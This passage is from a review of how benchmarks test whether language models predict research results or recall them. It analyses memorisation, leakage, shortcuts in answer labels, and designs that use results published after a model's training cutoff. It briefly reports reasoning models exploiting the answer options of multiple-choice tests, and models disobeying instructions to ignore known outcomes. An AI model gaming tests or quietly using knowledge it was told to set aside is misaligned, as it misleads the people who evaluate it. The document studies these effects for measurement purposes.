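*IDRBench* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) compared restricted and full text directly. It tests whether models recognise good combinations of ideas from different disciplines. Annotators identified 335 interdisciplinary papers and, for each, the earlier papers whose ideas it combined. In one task, a model reads the titles and abstracts of two earlier papers and judges whether combining them would make a promising project. About one pair in eleven comes from a real interdisciplinary paper, and the rest are random. The model never sees the paper that combined the ideas.

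The researchers repeated this task on 200 items with the full text of the earlier papers. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of real pairs a model finds with the share of its chosen pairs that are real.

| Model | Title and abstract | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.734 | 0.723 |
| o3-mini | 0.683 | 0.699 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.782 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.780 | 0.739 |
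| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.795 | 0.723 |

Providing full papers did not notably improve scores, and four of the five models scored lower with them. Shen and colleagues suggest that the models had already memorised the body of the papers, or similar text. If so, a model could recall the rest from the abstract alone, and withholding the full text would do little to limit what it knew.

A simpler explanation is that the abstracts contain everything the task requires. Telling a real pair from a random one depends mostly on what the papers are about, and an abstract describes that well. The extra text may also have distracted the models, which would explain why most scores fell. Memory could explain only why they did not rise. The changes in score could also be due to chance. If the sample kept the benchmark's proportions, it had only about 18 real pairs, so a few different answers could change F1 by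 several points.

Comparing familiar and unfamiliar papers could help separate these explanations. If models fill in the missing text from memory, providing the full paper should help more when the paper is unfamiliar. If abstracts are enough, providing the full paper should make little difference in either case.

### Longer contexts and selected facts

Lee and colleagues had a similar result when they tripled the word limit in EconCausal. The higher limit added 0.66 points, while in a separate test, supplying a context rather than none added 5.65. Supplying the context also raised macro-F1 from 0.383 to 0.480, so the benefit was not confined to the common labels.

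Longer contexts bring only a small gain, perhaps because the first 100 words contain most of the relevant facts, or because they are enough for a model to recognise the study. Lee and colleagues suggest adding specific information, such as details of the sample and the research method, instead of just allowing more words.

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, varied which facts the model received. Their 405 questions ask for the outcomes of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from papers published after March 2025. Experts described each experiment without its results and listed useful background facts, mostly from earlier studies that the paper cites. The researchers turned off web search for all 15 models so that none could look up the published result. They then compared five conditions:

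- No background: the model receives only the setup, the measurements taken and the question.
- Expert background: it also receives the experts' list of facts.
- Self-generated background: the model writes its own list of facts before answering.
- Combined background: it receives the experts' list and its own.
- Filtered background: it receives the experts' list without the facts it already knows. To find these, the researchers turned each fact into a question and removed it if the model answered correctly.

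Models scored 14 to 26 percent, and human experts scored about 20 percent. Giving models the experts' background knowledge raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, with gains of 1.2 to 5.8 points for individual models. Background knowledge that the models generated themselves lowered accuracy for most of them, and adding it to the experts' list rarely helped.

The filtered condition shows why it is hard to remove text without affecting reasoning. Every model had already learned more than 70 percent of the experts' facts, yet most did better when the list included the facts they had already learned. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that restating a fact draws attention to it and helps the model apply it. Because the experts who chose the facts had access to the results, the list may also work as a hint, as the supplied facts did in the KRUX experiments. A model that has memorised the paper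 may get the same help without the list, since it may recall which facts mattered.

Some outcomes do not follow from the description. Human experts rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They correctly answered about 5 percent of the questions they rated lowest and about 80 percent of those they rated highest. The models' own ratings did not reliably track their accuracy, but the models did better on questions that the experts considered more predictable.

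Builders of other benchmarks could use such ratings to check for memorisation. If experts agree that the text is not enough to predict certain results, a model that often predicts them correctly has probably used information from outside the text. The low scores in SciPredict give little sign of this.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

When the builders delete a sentence, the model cannot read it. Instructing the model to ignore a memory is a weaker limit, because it works only if the model can and does comply.

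*PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which several AI agents turn a research idea and a log of experiments into a full paper. To test it, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to reconstruct ideas and logs from 200 papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2025, and removed authors, titles, citations and web links from these materials. They also instructed the models in every system they compared to write as if they had no prior knowledge of the topic, to use only the supplied material, and not to recall or reconstruct any published paper.

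The stripped material could still identify a paper. In one example from Song and colleagues, the summary of the idea includes the method's name, TSAM, which is also the first word of the paper's title. A model that had memorised the paper could easily have identified it from that name.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that models may not follow the instruction perfectly, but argue that the comparison is still fair because all the systems use the same instruction and the same underlying model. That holds only if each system gives the model a similar opportunity to use its memory. PaperOrchestra calls language models about 60 to 70 times per paper, while the simplest system in the comparison makes a single call, so leakage could differ between them. Running each system with and without the instruction would show the instruction's effect, but not how much the model still relies on memory when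 given it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can act as if they did not know an outcome. They used yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 had been resolved before the knowledge cutoffs of all nine models, and about 275 after. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the models could do this, they should have forecast both sets equally well.

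The measure was the Brier score, (p − y)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models remember widely reported events more strongly.

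The older questions were not noticeably easier. Early forecasts by Metaculus users had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, a difference of 0.011. With the instruction in place, the models' average gap was at least 0.064. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the later cutoff, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions about events after both cutoffs, so general ability does not explain the difference.

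Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little further difference once the models had the instruction. The three models trained specifically for reasoning had a larger remaining gap than the other six (0.097 compared with 0.067). They may have been worse at following the instruction, as Li and colleagues suggest, or they may have memorised more of the relevant material.

Builders cannot rule out leakage by reading the models' explanations. The forecasts were still too good, even though 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' explanations contained no information from after the permitted date. In one of the obvious exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100 percent probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and its explanation included the fact that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the accession.

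These questions concern news events, and the results may differ for research findings. If famous outcomes are harder to suppress, an instruction would probably work least well for well-known studies like Card and Krueger's and better for obscure papers. But a small gap for obscure papers might only mean that the model remembered little to begin with. A later paper, *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), studies the same problem in simulated people, using prompts that name an item and state that the person does not know it.

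## Giving every item and every model the same format

Song and colleagues defended their comparison by pointing out that every system received the same instruction. Many benchmark builders go further and standardise the whole test, giving every item and every model the same format. This makes comparisons between models fairer and shortcuts easier to measure, but it does not remove what a model remembers. Builders can standardise at three points:

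| What they fix | What this removes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The item: its fields, length and style | Phrasing and layout carried over from the paper | Facts that identify the study |
| The answer: a set of labels or a scoring rule | Credit for vague or oddly formatted answers | How often each label is correct |
| The run: the prompt, tools and settings | Extra help or extra text for some models | What each model learned in training |

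EconCausal gives every item a short context and names the treatment and outcome in fewer than ten words each. Every model gets the same prompt and the same four labels. The runs are still not fully uniform, because Lee and colleagues kept each provider's default settings, including those that control how much answers vary between attempts.

### RPC-Bench

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) standardised questions about full papers on a large scale in *RPC-Bench*. They started from OpenReview, a public website where computer science conferences post reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, called rebuttals. For example, a reviewer might ask why the authors did not test their method on a certain task, and the authors would explain in the rebuttal.

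GPT-4o split these exchanges into single comments with matching replies. Two other models then rewrote each pair as a question and answer, or as a claim to mark true or false. For the validation and test sets, human annotators chose the better version or wrote their own, and checked that the final paper contained the answer. The test set has 2,787 questions about 200 papers.

Models receive each paper either as text or as images of its pages. The two language models that agreed best with human raters grade the open answers for correctness, completeness and conciseness. Going by the published agreement figures, these are GPT-5 and Gemini 3, so GPT-5 helps to grade its own answers. The main quality score is the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, which is low if either is low. Informativeness is this score multiplied by conciseness, with conciseness expressed as a fraction of its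 maximum. GPT-5 had the best quality score, 68.2 out of 100, but its conciseness was only 54.9, so its informativeness was 37.5.

Scores were lower with page images than with text. GPT-5's score fell from 68.2 to 57.1 and Qwen3's from 56.3 to 20.2. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to weak visual reasoning, but the image version included only the first 15 pages, while the text version included everything that fitted into the model's context window. Some of the lost points may therefore come from questions about later pages.

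### The three safeguards

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the papers in training, and describe three safeguards. The first is a split by date, with papers from 2024 reserved for the test. This keeps the test papers out of the benchmark's own training set, but not out of the data that model developers collected. Most of the tested models came out in 2025 or later, and some of the test papers, such as AnimateDiff and Eureka, had been online as preprints since 2023. The selection also favoured accepted papers with at least 50 citations, which other documents are most likely to describe.

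The second safeguard is rewriting, which makes it harder for a model to recognise an exchange by its wording. Rewriting does not change the substance of the answers, which come from the authors' public replies, so a model could still have learned them from the paper or the rebuttal.

The third safeguard is to test all models under identical settings, which Chen and colleagues say reduces any remaining effects of contamination. Identical settings prevent one model from gaining an advantage through a better prompt, but they cannot equalise what the models learned beforehand. In the formula from the previous section, A = r + m(1 − r), *r* is the accuracy without memory and *m* is the share of items whose answer the model recalls. If two models both have *r* = 60 percent, but one recalls 10 percent of the answers and the other 50 percent, they score 64 and 80 percent, and the whole gap comes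 from memory.

Memorisation can differ widely between models. In EconCausal's recall probe, Gemini 3.1 Pro fully identified most of the papers, while GPT-5.2 fully identified fewer than one in ten with the same prompt.

Even equal exposure would distort the comparison. If two models recall the same share of answers, the gap between their scores is:

A₁ − A₂ = (1 − m)(r₁ − r₂)

When *m* is 50 percent, a real difference of 20 points between two models shrinks to 10 in their scores, but the better model would still rank first.

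### Scores of newer models

Chen and colleagues also argue that if memorisation were the main driver, scores should rise steadily with newer models, which they do not in the results. The table compares successive versions of five models, all given the papers as text.

| Older and newer version | Quality | Conciseness | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | 68.2 → 65.4 | 54.9 → 53.8 | 1,717 → 1,809 |
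| Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5 → 64.6 | 41.4 → 31.0 | 2,110 → 3,925 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 60.8 → 61.5 | 54.9 → 52.8 | 1,742 → 1,929 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, V3.2 | 56.3 → 56.9 | 54.8 → 56.3 | 1,494 → 1,509 |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7 | 59.2 → 53.0 | 43.4 → 54.3 | 2,128 → 1,210 |

The pattern is uneven, but it is weak evidence about memory, because ability, training data and answer style all change between versions. The two largest changes in quality came with the two largest changes in length. Claude's answers nearly doubled in length and its quality score rose by 6 points, while GLM's answers shrank by almost half and its score fell by 6. A longer answer has more chances to include what the graders are looking for. Claude's answers also averaged well over the 3,000-character limit that the prompt set for every model.

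Training on the benchmark's own examples had a similar effect. It made Qwen3 8B's answers shorter but did not improve its understanding of the papers. Its conciseness rose from 48.2 to 78.6 and its informativeness from 17.0 to 27.6, but its quality score did not improve.

A score can also fall when a model recalls more answers from memory. Suppose the quality score is the share of correct answers. A new version recalls 30 percent of the answers instead of 20, but its accuracy on the remaining questions drops from 60 to 50 percent because it answers too briefly. Its score then falls from 68 to 65 percent. A steady rise would not have proved memorisation either, since newer models are usually more capable. A later knowledge cutoff also adds little exposure if the older model had already seen the papers.

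Chen and colleagues' other argument is stronger. They point out that most questions need evidence from several parts of a long paper, so recalling an isolated fact is rarely enough. The argument is weaker for the true-or-false claims, which make up about a quarter of the benchmark. A closed-book test would measure how often models can answer without seeing the paper.

### Shortcuts in a fixed set of labels

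A fixed set of answers makes scoring simple and consistent, but a model can exploit how often each answer is correct. In Task 2 of EconCausal, copying the related study's label would score 70.12 percent, not far below the models' average of 74.75 percent.

The models did much worse on the rarer labels. Averaged over the tasks, they were right on 77.6 percent of items labelled "+" and 64.0 percent of those labelled "−", but only 35.2 percent of those labelled "Mixed" and 19.16 percent of those labelled "None" (no significant effect). GPT-4o was also badly miscalibrated on "None" items. On those in finance, its stated probabilities differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 points.

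The weak results on "None" are some evidence against widespread recall. A model that remembers a paper's result should recall a null result as readily as an increase. If the models had recalled and used the results of half the papers, whatever the label, they would have been right on at least half of the "None" items. On Task 1 they were right on 18 percent of these in economics and 10 percent in finance. These figures are only a rough upper limit on recall, since people may write less about null results, which would make them harder to remember. They are also averages across models, so a few models could recall far more than the rest.

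### Macro-F1

Accuracy hides such weaknesses because common labels dominate it. Macro-F1 gives each label equal weight. For one label, the F1 score is:

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (items with that label + times the model gave that label)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels. A model loses points both for missing a label and for using it too often. In the invented example below, two models each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly.

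| Label | Items | Model A: given / correct | Model A: F1 | Model B: given / correct | Model B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 60 | 74 / 57 | 0.85 | 53 / 46 | 0.81 |
| − | 25 | 26 / 18 | 0.71 | 26 / 19 | 0.75 |
| None | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 14 / 7 | 0.58 |
| Mixed | 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 7 / 3 | 0.50 |
| All | 100 | Accuracy 75% | Macro-F1 0.39 | Accuracy 75% | Macro-F1 0.66 |

Model A never correctly identifies a null or mixed result. Its accuracy does not show this, but its macro-F1 is much lower than Model B's.

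Macro-F1 also helps interpret Lee and colleagues' check on wording. Their word classifier, tested only on papers it had not trained on, answered about 47 percent of the finance items correctly, fewer than a model that always answers "+". But its macro-F1 was 0.296, compared with 0.180 for always answering "+", so it had learned something about the other labels. The language models averaged 0.421, which means simple word associations explain only part of their performance.

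Copying the related study's label gives a macro-F1 of 0.420. On the same task, the closed models averaged 0.558 and the open models 0.397, so the open models did no better than copying on either measure.

A handful of rare items can change macro-F1 a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on Task 2 was 90.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 86.6 to 93.9. Its macro-F1 was 0.840, with a much wider interval from 0.617 to 0.916. Reporting both measures is safer than relying on either one.

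### Changing the prompt

Using one prompt for all models may also favour those that its wording happens to suit. Lee and colleagues therefore ran Tasks 2 and 3 with three versions of the prompt. The standard version gives the model the role of an expert economist and defines the four labels. A simpler version leaves out the role and the definitions. The third includes an instruction to treat the related study only as background and to judge the target setting independently.

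The overall pattern was the same with all three wordings, and Task 3, which has false labels, remained harder than Task 2. The main findings therefore do not depend on one wording. The check does little to test for memorisation, because all three versions contain the same context and the same clues to the source paper.

The type of model mattered more. Lee and colleagues compared base versions of two Qwen3 models with versions trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions scored 5 points higher on Task 2 and 20 points higher on Task 3. Developers make these versions by further training the base model, so both should have memorised much the same papers, and most of the gain probably comes from how the models handle the prompt.

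### Answer options as clues

Multiple-choice questions standardise the answer further, but the options can help a model find it. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They compared accuracy with *k* options on display (A_MC) and with no options at all (A_FT). A model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer should gain a little from the options, so they subtracted that gain:

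E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

If a model gets 60 percent right without options, guessing the rest from four options should raise its score to 70 percent. A score of 78 percent would mean that it gained another 8 points from information in the options. Large reasoning models gained substantially when they could see the options while reasoning. When they saw the options only after reasoning, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options.

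Answer options can reveal the correct answer even without the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), *Gemini 3.1 Pro* saw only the options for 8,128 legal questions and chose correctly on 49.3 percent, 24 points above chance. The researchers found no evidence that this excess came from recall, but they couldn't test this conclusively because they lacked an equally capable model with an early enough training cutoff.

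### None of the Others

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" to separate reasoning from memorisation. The new option then became the correct choice. For example, a question about the capital of Australia would offer three wrong cities and the new option, but not Canberra. A model that had only learned to link the question with the word "Canberra" would have no matching option to choose.

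They used two sets of exam questions, each in English and Spanish. One was MMLU, a public benchmark that models have probably seen, and the other was a private set of university entrance questions. The table shows results on MMLU in English as of early 2025. The last column gives the loss as a share of the original score.

| Model | Original | Modified | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
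| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

Across 16 models, the average relative drop was 57 percent on MMLU and 50 percent on the private questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues see the larger drop on the public set as a sign of contamination. It could also reflect the material, because MMLU includes professional-level questions and the private set does not. Their averages show slightly larger drops in translation than in the original language, at 58.4 versus 56.9 percent for MMLU and 50.2 versus 49.8 percent for the private questions, although they report the opposite pattern, which would fit memorisation.

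Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with medical exam questions and asked the models to reason step by step. The drop in accuracy ranged from 8.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 38.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. They modified 100 questions but kept only the 68 where a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct, since in medicine the second-best treatment may be a reasonable answer when the best one is removed. Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the options automatically, so some of the errors they counted may have been defensible answers.

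A drop can also occur because a model avoids the new option. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9 percent is far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so it must have been avoiding the correct one. The video models in *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero, even when it was right. According to *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), models that reliably pick the correct answer to a question may still pick a wrong one when the correct one is removed. Finding an answer and rejecting every option appear to be partly separate skills.

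Raman and colleagues used a more balanced design. Each question had four options, and "none" replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest. A model therefore could not gain by always choosing "none", and a model that always avoided it would not get every question wrong. This design weakened the options shortcut and narrowed the gap between reasoning models and others.

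Newer models often handle the "none of the above" option much better. In *DialToM* (2026), a test about predicting how conversations develop, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 93 to 99 percent of the time when it was the correct answer, and at most 4 percent of the time when it was not. But models can choose the option correctly without sound reasoning. On finance questions with missing information, *RealFin* (2026) found that several models chose "none of the above" more than 85 percent of the time, yet gave a valid explanation in only 8 to 30 percent of cases.

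The method also prevents less reliance on memory than its name suggests. A model that has memorised that Canberra is the capital can still choose "None of the other answers" when Canberra is missing from the options. Similarly, if a builder replaced "+" with that option in the minimum-wage item, a model that had memorised Card and Krueger's result could reject every remaining label without reasoning about the labour market.

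## Using results the model cannot have seen

A model that remembers a result can use it whatever the format of the question. Researchers can rule this out by asking about results that were not public when the model's training ended. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models* that a model's outputs can be used in prediction research on one condition, that nothing in the researcher's sample has leaked into the training data. Meeting this condition also avoids a second problem, since Lopez-Lira and colleagues proved that forecasting skill is non-identified for events within the training period.

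Researchers can wait for new papers, run new experiments or generate artificial data. Each method has its own drawbacks, and some information can still leak with any of them.

| Source of the results | What could still leak | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Papers released after the cutoff | Earlier drafts, talks, slides and news reports | Few papers qualify, and newer models may have read them |
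| Experiments run for the test | Published results of similar experiments | Time and computing power, which favour small, quick experiments |
| Data generated by a program | The program's habits, if models have trained on its output | The answers are true only of the simulated data |

### Forecasting registered trials

Economists often register a trial before they know its results, publishing a description of the treatment, the outcomes and the planned analysis. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave such descriptions to six language models and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. The models had no web access or other tools.

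Vivalt looked for registered studies whose findings first became public in 2026. Of 100 candidates, 39 met this condition and had detailed enough registrations. Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the registrations alone, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. One question is by how many percentage points a group of pricing offers will change the probability that a shop visitor buys something.

This produced 14,103 questions, but most had no matching figure in the finished paper. Vivalt matched the rest to reported results, converted the effects to standard deviations and removed poor matches, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The score is the mean squared error:

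MSE = average of (forecast effect − reported effect)²

Vivalt averaged the errors within each paper and then across papers, so a paper with hundreds of questions counts no more than one with a few. A lower average error is better.

Each model forecast only results released after its own cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is April 30, 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting each effect from the average of the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero.

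| | From January 2026 | From February 2026 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 36 | 32 | 21 |
| Questions | 1,459 | 1,386 | 862 |
| GPT-5.1, cutoff September 2024 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, cutoff August 2025 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5, cutoff December 2025 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra, cutoff April 2026 | – | – | 0.021 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.035 |
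| Always zero | 0.086 | 0.054 | 0.040 |

The average of the other papers is easy to beat because it ignores what the treatment was. Vivalt therefore added a harder comparison, which uses an older collection of trials to predict a trial's result from past trials of the same treatment and outcome. After rescaling to match the effect sizes in the new sample, this method had an error of 0.035. The difference from GPT-6 Astra's error was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so the evidence that the model beats a good summary of past research is weaker than the evidence that it beats a simple average.

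For each forecast, the models also gave a range meant to contain the reported effect 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time. Wider ranges tended to come with larger errors, so the width of a range was some indication of how hard the result was to predict.

### Earlier talks, slides and news reports

A new paper can report results that were already public. Vivalt searched companion papers, talks, seminar abstracts, authors' web pages and news reports for earlier disclosure of specific results. Seminar and conference abstracts had revealed findings from three experiments, and presentation slides and a programme report had revealed findings from two more. In another case, an author had described a finding in the media without naming the experiment. Vivalt excluded every paper with a possible disclosure, even if the disclosure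 concerned only one result.

The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers, but some for papers that Vivalt had excluded. The models therefore report at least some of what they remember, which makes the lack of reports for the 39 papers more informative, although they may not report everything.

Claude Opus 4.6's error on the newest papers was almost as low as GPT-6 Astra's, even though its training data ended eight months earlier, in August 2025. If GPT-6 Astra's accuracy came from results that leaked in early 2026, Opus 4.6 should have done much worse. GPT-5.1's cutoff was 15 months before the first of these results came out, and its error on the full set was still about half that of the simple average.

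Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, since leaked results would probably be among them. With up to half of the papers removed, every model still had a lower error than the average of the remaining papers. This test is demanding because it removes good forecasts along with any that relied on leaked results.

Five registrations included findings from a pilot, a small trial run before the main study. The plan for a study of nursing homes, for example, gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in three outcomes from its pilot. A model can legitimately use such figures, but this is easier than forecasting from a description alone. Three of the pilot papers supplied 611 of GPT-6 Astra's 862 questions. Without them, its error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the other papers, so the pilots do not explain its advantage.

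The models are therefore very unlikely to have made these forecasts by recalling the source papers. Their training data probably included many earlier studies of tutoring, job training and cash incentives, and they may have relied heavily on that domain knowledge. Vivalt did not test how much of the accuracy came from domain knowledge and how much from reasoning about the particular trial.

### Why this does not measure recall on older papers

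Good forecasts of new results show that a model can predict findings without recalling them, but not whether it relies on recall when it has memorised the answer. In the formula A = r + m(1 − r), a test on new papers estimates *r*, the accuracy without memory, but not *m*, the share of older items whose answers the model recalls. A model that scores 70 percent on new papers would score 70 percent on equally difficult older papers if it recalled none of the answers, and 85 percent if it recalled half of them.

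To estimate *m*, researchers would have to repeat the test on older trials with similar registrations, treatments and effect sizes. Vivalt's sample contains no such trials. It also over-represents studies with detailed registrations, which may be the easiest to forecast. Forecast errors tended to be smaller for studies with longer descriptions, although other differences between the studies could explain this.

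### EconCausal's post-cutoff pairs

EconCausal allows a comparison between older and newer papers. Lee and colleagues built 101 extra pairs for Task 2, in which the model predicts a target study's result from a related finding. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued all the target papers after August 31, 2025. On these newer papers, accuracy fell by 4.67 points on average for the closed models and rose by 1.01 points for the open ones.

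| Model | Main set, 415 pairs | Post-cutoff set, 101 pairs | Change in points | Papers fully identified in the recall probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 82.2% | −8.42 | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 79.2% | −7.06 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6% | 72.3% | −5.31 | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3% | 84.2% | +4.88 | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.4% | 55.5% | −20.94 | 4.4% |
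| Qwen3 32B | 77.8% | 86.1% | +8.31 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.8% | 50.5% | −16.25 | 0.0% |
| Closed average | 77.9% | 73.2% | −4.67 | 22.7% |
| Open average | 69.4% | 70.4% | +1.01 | 0.6% |

Most of the changes for single models could be due to chance. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is approximately:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/415 + p₂(1 − p₂)/101)

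With the closed models' average accuracies, the margin is about 9.5 points, and nearly all of it comes from the small post-cutoff set. It is somewhat smaller for models with very high scores, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula treats every pair as independent, but pairs that share a paper tend to be right or wrong together. Lee and colleagues' intervals for the main set allow for this and are up to 1.6 times as wide as the formula gives. A change of less than about 9 points in a single model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

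Scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2 1B fell by more than chance would readily explain. Memory is unlikely to explain this, because the two models identified few or none of the source papers in the recall probe. Scores for the three Gemini models that identified the most papers fell by 6.9 points on average, compared with 3.9 for the other nine closed models. Recall would produce this pattern, but the difference is small and the sets are noisy.

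The open models could also serve as a rough control. They identified hardly any papers, so their change of +1.01 points might reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets. If so, the closed models did 5.7 points worse than expected on new papers, and recall could explain the gap. But Claude Haiku 4.5 alone accounts for a large part of that gap, and the same pairs may not be difficult for both open and closed models.

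The sets differ in more than exposure. Every paper in the main set later appeared in one of eight leading journals. The new target papers had only just come out as working papers, and their related findings could come from studies outside those journals. If the two studies in a pair agree more often in one set than in the other, copying the related finding will also work better in that set.

The date does not guarantee that the models had never seen the results. Vivalt lists August 2025 as the end of Claude Opus 4.6's training data, right before the first target papers came out, and economists often share drafts before the bureau issues them. If the models had seen some of the results in the new set, the fall would be smaller and part of any effect of recall would be hidden.

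### Publication dates and unpublished studies

Earlier drafts are a more serious problem when researchers use the journal publication date to judge whether a model could have seen a result. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested models on 276 field experiments (studies of people's behaviour in real settings) published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. For each of 1,261 conclusions, the model read a description of the experiment and chose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that the two variables were unrelated. GPT-4o chose correctly 78 percent of the time when it reasoned step by step.

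GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and its accuracy was higher for papers from 2024 than for papers from any other year. Chen, Hu and Lu conclude that memorisation is less of a concern. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because papers in these journals often circulate as working papers for a year or more before publication, as Card and Krueger's study did. GPT-4o may therefore have been trained on earlier versions of many of the 2024 papers. BrainBench and AGENTIDEABENCH also used publication dates as evidence against memorisation, and the same question about earlier versions applies to them.

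Unpublished studies avoid some of this uncertainty. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in each condition, then calculated the effect from the difference between conditions instead of asking the model for it directly.

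An earlier version of the work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, and 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished. If GPT-4 had relied mainly on having read the published papers, it should have done worse on the unpublished studies. Memory could still have helped with the published ones, because correlations also depend on how widely the effects in each group vary. As in Vivalt's sample, results can also reach the public through talks or posted data before a paper comes out.

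### Drops after the cutoff

Other economic tests compare models' performance on the same kind of task using old and new material. *Teaching to the Test*, a Federal Reserve study published by Dunn, Meade and colleagues in December 2025, used the minutes of the committee that sets US interest rates. The researchers compared models' topic labels for the text with labels experts had assigned by hand. They reported that some models did worse on new minutes and others did better.

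A newer abstract of the study, in the programme for the American Economic Association's *Large Language Models in Macroeconomics* session planned for January 2027, is less equivocal. It reports excellent performance on text from before 2025 and a substantial drop on new text, and attributes part of the success on the older text to leakage. The change between versions suggests that the result depends on which models and minutes the researchers include. The labels were new, so the models may have benefited from familiarity with the minutes or commentary on them rather than from memorised answers. New minutes may also discuss less familiar topics.

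*ChatMacro*, from the same session, makes a more direct comparison. Alam and colleagues asked ChatGPT to forecast US inflation in real time, when no one knew the answer, and its forecasts were mostly inaccurate and out of date. When they asked it to forecast past inflation as if it were still in the future, it was about as accurate as standard methods. Recall of the published figures would explain the difference.

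Memory can also affect a task that does not ask for a forecast. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had models rate the sentiment of financial text, and sometimes told them the ratings would be used to predict share returns or earnings. This made the ratings better predictors before the models' knowledge cutoff, but not after it. If the models had been reading the text better, the benefit should have continued past the cutoff, so they may instead have adjusted their ratings towards outcomes they remembered.

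### Newly run experiments

Researchers can avoid the problem of earlier drafts by producing the results themselves. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, did this for eight small machine-learning tasks from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. They built the test in four steps:

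1. They chose a working solution for each task with a score near the middle of the public leaderboard.
2. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed changes to it, with half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it.
3. The model that proposed a change also wrote the code for it, and the researchers ran the code to obtain a new score.
4. Five models read the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the changes to the code, then predicted the new score.

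This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 had usable results. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all the changes on that task. They then used *R*² to measure how closely the predicted changes followed the actual ones. It is 1 if the two have an exact linear relationship and 0 if they have none.

| Model | R² | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
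| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

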